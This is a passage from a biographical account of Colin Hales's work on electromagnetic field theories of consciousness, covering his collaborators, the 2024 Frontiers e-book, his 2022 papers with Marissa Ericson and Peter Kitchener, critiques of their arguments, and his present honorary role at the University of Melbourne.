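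## Work on consciousness with Marissa Ericson and others, and the present role

Hales told Hunt that he had spent 22 years in "a bubble of silence". Other people who placed consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field were also isolated, scattered around the world and mostly out of touch with each other. This began to change for Hales in about 2019, when Hunt messaged him "out of nowhere". Marissa Ericson, a colleague of Hunt's, had sent Hunt the long 2014 article in which Hales linked the field to consciousness. Hunt belonged to a small group centred on the University of California, Santa Barbara, which also included the psychologist Jonathan Schooler. Hales now had several people to talk to about the subject, though by 2025 he and Hunt had still never met in person.

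### A collection of field theories

The group put together a collection of articles that *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* and *Frontiers in Psychology* published one at a time from 2021. The complete e-book, *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* (Hunt, Schooler and colleagues, 2024), contains 14 articles and an editorial. Its seven editors were Hales, Hunt, Schooler, Ericson of the University of Southern California, Johnjoe McFadden of the University of Surrey, Arnaud Delorme of a brain research centre in France, and Mostyn Jones, retired from Washington & Jefferson College.

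The collection partly celebrated the anniversary of Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 proposal to look for the neural correlates of consciousness, which made the subject respectable in neuroscience. Hunt, Jones and colleagues (2024) judge in the editorial, *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*, that 33 years of this work have perhaps not brought researchers much closer to a theory that most of them accept. Hunt drafted the editorial, Ericson and Schooler are credited with conceiving and supervising it, and Hales reviewed and edited it.

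The contributors agree that fields matter but on little else. Joachim Keppler places consciousness in the zero-point field, the background energy of empty space in quantum physics. Lawrence Ward and Ramón Guevara place it in a field generated by part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Hunt and Schooler favour a "general resonance theory", in which small centres of consciousness merge into a larger one when they oscillate together. Ericson also worked on this theory, in a review she wrote with Asa Young and Hunt about the slow rhythms that the brain shares with the rest of the body. In their account, the slowest rhythm shared by all the parts determines how those parts combine.

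Hales thinks the collection gave the field "a big shake-up" and may be a turning point, but that is hard to see from outside. Six of the 14 articles have at least one of the seven editors as an author, so much of the collection comes from people who were already convinced. McFadden (2023), in *Consciousness*, complains that two recent reviews of theories of consciousness discussed no electromagnetic ones. Hales and Ericson were slightly more optimistic, because a survey of 22 theories had included the electromagnetic one just as their article went to press.

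Koch's views are better evidence that opinion is shifting. He once told Nautilus that the brain's fields were like the sounds of a beating heart, which help a doctor make a diagnosis but do nothing for the body. He has since co-written a paper that, according to Hunt, uses ephaptic coupling to explain influences in the brain that travel too fast for ordinary nerve signals. In *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields*, an opinion article apparently about the same paper, Hunt wrote that the paper could bring the subject in from the fringes of neuroscience. Hales called Koch's change of mind "a great relief". But the finding concerns how neurons coordinate, so someone could accept it and still think that consciousness comes from the neurons.

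### Every correlate as an electromagnetic one

Hales and Ericson published their own contribution in June 2022, when Ericson was in the Department of Psychology and Clinical Neuroscience at the University of Southern California. Hales wrote the first draft and both revised it.

Hales and Ericson start with the limits of neural correlates. A researcher looking for one never observes another person's experience, only that person's report of it, which they compare to hearsay. Even the right correlate would not explain why that brain activity comes with experience. Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, correlates force with acceleration very accurately, but it does not describe what it is like to be the mass.

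Philosophers call this kind of gap strong emergence, in which a whole has a property that nobody can derive from its parts, however well they know the parts. In weak emergence, the property can be derived. Bumblebee flight was a mystery until scientists understood the turbulence around the wings and could explain it with ordinary physics. Hales and Ericson want science to explain consciousness in the same way.

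Part I of the article is an argument by elimination. Of the four fundamental forces, the strong and weak nuclear forces act inside the atomic nucleus. Gravity is weaker than electromagnetism by at least 16 orders of magnitude, according to Hales and Ericson (for two protons it is about 36), so it can hardly affect how brain tissue works. That leaves electromagnetism, which binds electrons to nuclei and atoms into molecules, and drives ions through their channels. Touch and sound are also electromagnetic, because the atoms of a fingertip and a table repel each other electrically, and sound travels as atoms push on their neighbours.

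Hales and Ericson conclude that every correlate of consciousness is an electromagnetic correlate, even when a theory describes it in other terms. The correlate might be neurons that fire in step in one theory and a "global workspace" that makes information available across the brain in another, but both are part of the brain's electromagnetic activity. Hales and Ericson review six families of theory (neurobiological, computational, higher-order, "fundamental", quantum and electromagnetic) and find the same gap in each.

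The last family includes Hales's own theory, which they also criticize. They write that fields "formally fail to explain P-Consciousness", because nothing in the physics of fields specifies what it is like to be a field. They claim instead to have found where to look for an explanation.

The elimination is mostly sound, but Hales and Ericson go too far when they say that people *are* electromagnetic field objects in their entirety. Physicists treat electrons and nuclei as sources of the field, not parts of it. The size and solidity of atoms also depend on quantum rules such as the exclusion principle, which prevents electrons from occupying the same state. Hales and Ericson treat these rules as constraints on the field, but that is a matter of interpretation. It is standard physics that electromagnetism is the force behind nearly everything brain tissue does above the level of the atomic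 nucleus, and most of Part I needs only this more modest claim.

Their use of evidence is a bigger problem. They argue that thirty years of research on correlates provides a large body of evidence that electromagnetic fields can produce experience, because every recording and every brain scan involves electromagnetism. But any result would have counted, even one that traced consciousness to the liver, so the evidence fits every theory equally well and can't favour one of them.

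### What singles out a brain

By the same reasoning, a car is electromagnetic, as Hales and Ericson acknowledge, and so are a computer, lunch, a pile of dirt, a tree and a dog. Being electromagnetic therefore can't be what makes a brain conscious, or the car would be conscious too.

Hales and Ericson answer that the brain's field has a special organisation. The liver and heart are also electromagnetic, but their cells don't produce a field of the right form. Unconscious processes in the brain don't either, because they lack some extra structure that conscious ones have. Hales and Ericson don't say what this structure is, but they expect that one of the existing theories, or a combination of them, will turn out to describe it.

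This answer is reasonable, but it leaves the hard part, identifying which organisation matters, to the theories they started with. A supporter of global workspace theory can accept all of Part I without changing their view. So can a computationalist, who will point out that computers are on the list too and say that the organisation that matters is the pattern of computation, which a brain and a computer could share.

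To resist this, Hales and Ericson need the further premise that the detailed shape of the brain's own field matters. They argue for it by pointing out that a computer model of a kidney doesn't purify blood, a variant of Hales's point about simulated fire. Chalmers's reply applies here too, but the comparison still supports running an experiment that keeps the field, which is the purpose of the proposed chip.

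Hales and Ericson's argument about integrated information theory is weaker. The theory ties consciousness to how far a system's information belongs to the whole and not just to its separate parts. They find it hard to understand how the material could be irrelevant when the only thing known to be conscious is a brain made of electromagnetic fields. But that brain is also made of living cells and integrates information, so this single example can't show which of these features makes it conscious.

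Other contributors to the collection tried to specify which electromagnetic fields are conscious. McFadden accepts that most probably are not, and divides field theories into those in which the field affects behaviour, such as Hales's, and those in which it doesn't, such as Pockett's. For the first group, he proposes that a field is reportably conscious only if it can generate thoughts and communicate them through a motor system, such as the nerves that control speech. Influencing a neuron's firing takes a field of about 2 to 4 volts per metre, which requires thousands or millions of aligned neurons firing together. This rules out very small networks, and the criterion also excludes toasters and computers.

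Keppler, in the same e-book, doubts that any criterion of this kind is adequate. He asks why a restriction on a physical field's shape, or on what it can cause, should mark the point where experience begins, and calls this the demarcation problem. To avoid it, he supposes that every mode of vibration of the zero-point field carries an elementary shade of consciousness, so that no such point exists. Hales and Ericson regard views like this as placeholders for a law of nature that nobody has found.

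### A second kind of law

Part II is about how to find that law, and Hales and Ericson present it as speculation. It develops the dual-aspect science of Hales's 2014 book into a proposal for the standard model, physicists' account of the fundamental particles and forces. (Strictly, the standard model leaves out gravity. Hales and Ericson include it because they work from a popular chart that does.)

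In his book, Hales had already called for a second kind of law, about whatever underlies appearances. Hales and Ericson use "X" for the basic ingredient of this underlying structure and leave open what X is. Physicists have studied candidates, including strings, loops and cellular automata (grids of simple cells that update by fixed rules). Hales and Ericson suggest that the information in integrated information theory could be another, which would give that theory a place in physics.

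Roughly, researchers would build mathematical or computer models of large networks of X and search for one in which space, atoms and electromagnetic fields emerge. They would then have two descriptions of the same field, one of how it appears and one of what lies beneath. The difference between the two descriptions for a brain may reveal a principle that explains experience, which neuroscientists could then use to identify the right correlate. Hales and Ericson say they don't know the principle but "look forward to somebody discovering it".

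The first step alone would be one of the great achievements of physics. But if a physicist could derive the brain's field from a network of X, this deeper account of the field would still be a description from outside. One could still ask why *that* network comes with experience, and this question seems about as hard as the original hard problem. Hales and Ericson hope that comparing the two descriptions would close the gap, but they give no particular reason why it should.

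### Peter Kitchener and the neuroscientists

A few months earlier, in February 2022, Hales published a shorter article in the same collection with Peter Kitchener, a colleague in the University of Melbourne's Department of Anatomy and Physiology who also works with him on the chip. Kitchener and Hales ask why most neuroscientists ignore the question of how the brain produces consciousness. They present this neglect as a fair description of their profession but don't support it with a survey.

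Part of their explanation is that most funding goes to disorders of the nervous system, which researchers can study without a theory of consciousness. Another part is that neuroscientists have won Nobel prizes for showing how a nerve cell fires, how one cell signals to another and how single ion channels work, all without mentioning experience. Before 1990, raising the subject could also damage a career. A neuroscientist who suspects that consciousness emerges at some higher level than the one under study can also leave it to somebody else.

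Computing made this easier, according to Kitchener and Hales. Neuroscientists now tend to ask what sort of computer the brain is, and seldom whether it is one. If computation does everything in the brain, consciousness has no role, and saying that it "emerges" explains no more than saying that it happens. They note that geologists have never had to explain what it is like to be perovskite, a mineral made of atoms from the same periodic table as a brain. Kitchener and Hales presume that the mineral's field lacks whatever form produces experience.

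They argue that fields have the right general features. The brain's field fills the whole organ, has detail down to the scale of a membrane, and changes as fast as neural activity does. It is also a single object, which might explain why sight, sound and emotion come together in one experience. But fields don't stop at the skull, so the fields of two people in a room also add up to one field, even though the people don't share an experience. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy address this "boundary problem" in the collection's final article and look for a solution in the topology of fields, meaning the ways a field could divide into separate regions.

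Kitchener and Hales also discuss how brain activity gets its meaning. People don't confuse hunger with shortness of breath, for example. The meaning can't depend on where the signals come from, because a surgeon can evoke sensations by stimulating the cortex directly, and people feel limbs they have lost. Kitchener and Hales conclude that the meaning lies in the brain's own activity, and suggest looking for it in the physics that computer models leave out. The examples support the conclusion but not specifically the suggestion about physics, since they are just as compatible with a theory based entirely on which neurons are firing.

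The article is more cautious than the one with Ericson. Kitchener and Hales argue that neuroscientists should look for a theory of consciousness in electromagnetism first, but say they are not proposing one themselves. They allow that computation determines the details of an experience, while the electromagnetic field explains why there is any experience at all.

### Present role

As of May 2026, the University of Melbourne's staff page lists Hales as an Honorary Fellow in the Department of Anatomy and Physiology, a type of post that is usually unpaid. It lists 15 scholarly works but no projects, which probably means that no funded project runs through the university in his name.

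Both 2022 articles and the staff page list Hales in the university's Department of Anatomy and Physiology, and he named the same department to Hunt in 2025. The 2024 editorial lists him in the Department of Physics, which may have been a second affiliation or a mistake.

That editorial is Hales's latest publication on record, and there is no sign that he has changed jobs since. He has been more active in public discussion, including on the social network Bluesky, where he calls himself a "Neuroscientist/Engineer" whose mission is to build inorganic brain technology for machines that can handle novelty. In October 2025 he posted a computed slice through the field of a single pyramidal cell, the "lighthouse beam" of his doctoral work, and noted that a cubic millimetre of tissue holds 50,000 such cells.

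In other posts, Hales returns to a diagram with an empty box for an inorganic brain. He distinguishes a "simulant", a computer model of something, from a "replicant", which reproduces the physics that matters. He argues that people have built replicants of fire and flight, but not yet an inorganic one of the brain. In a November 2024 post that closed with "Let the silence commence," he wrote that he had been trying for a decade to get a good discussion of what belongs in the box.
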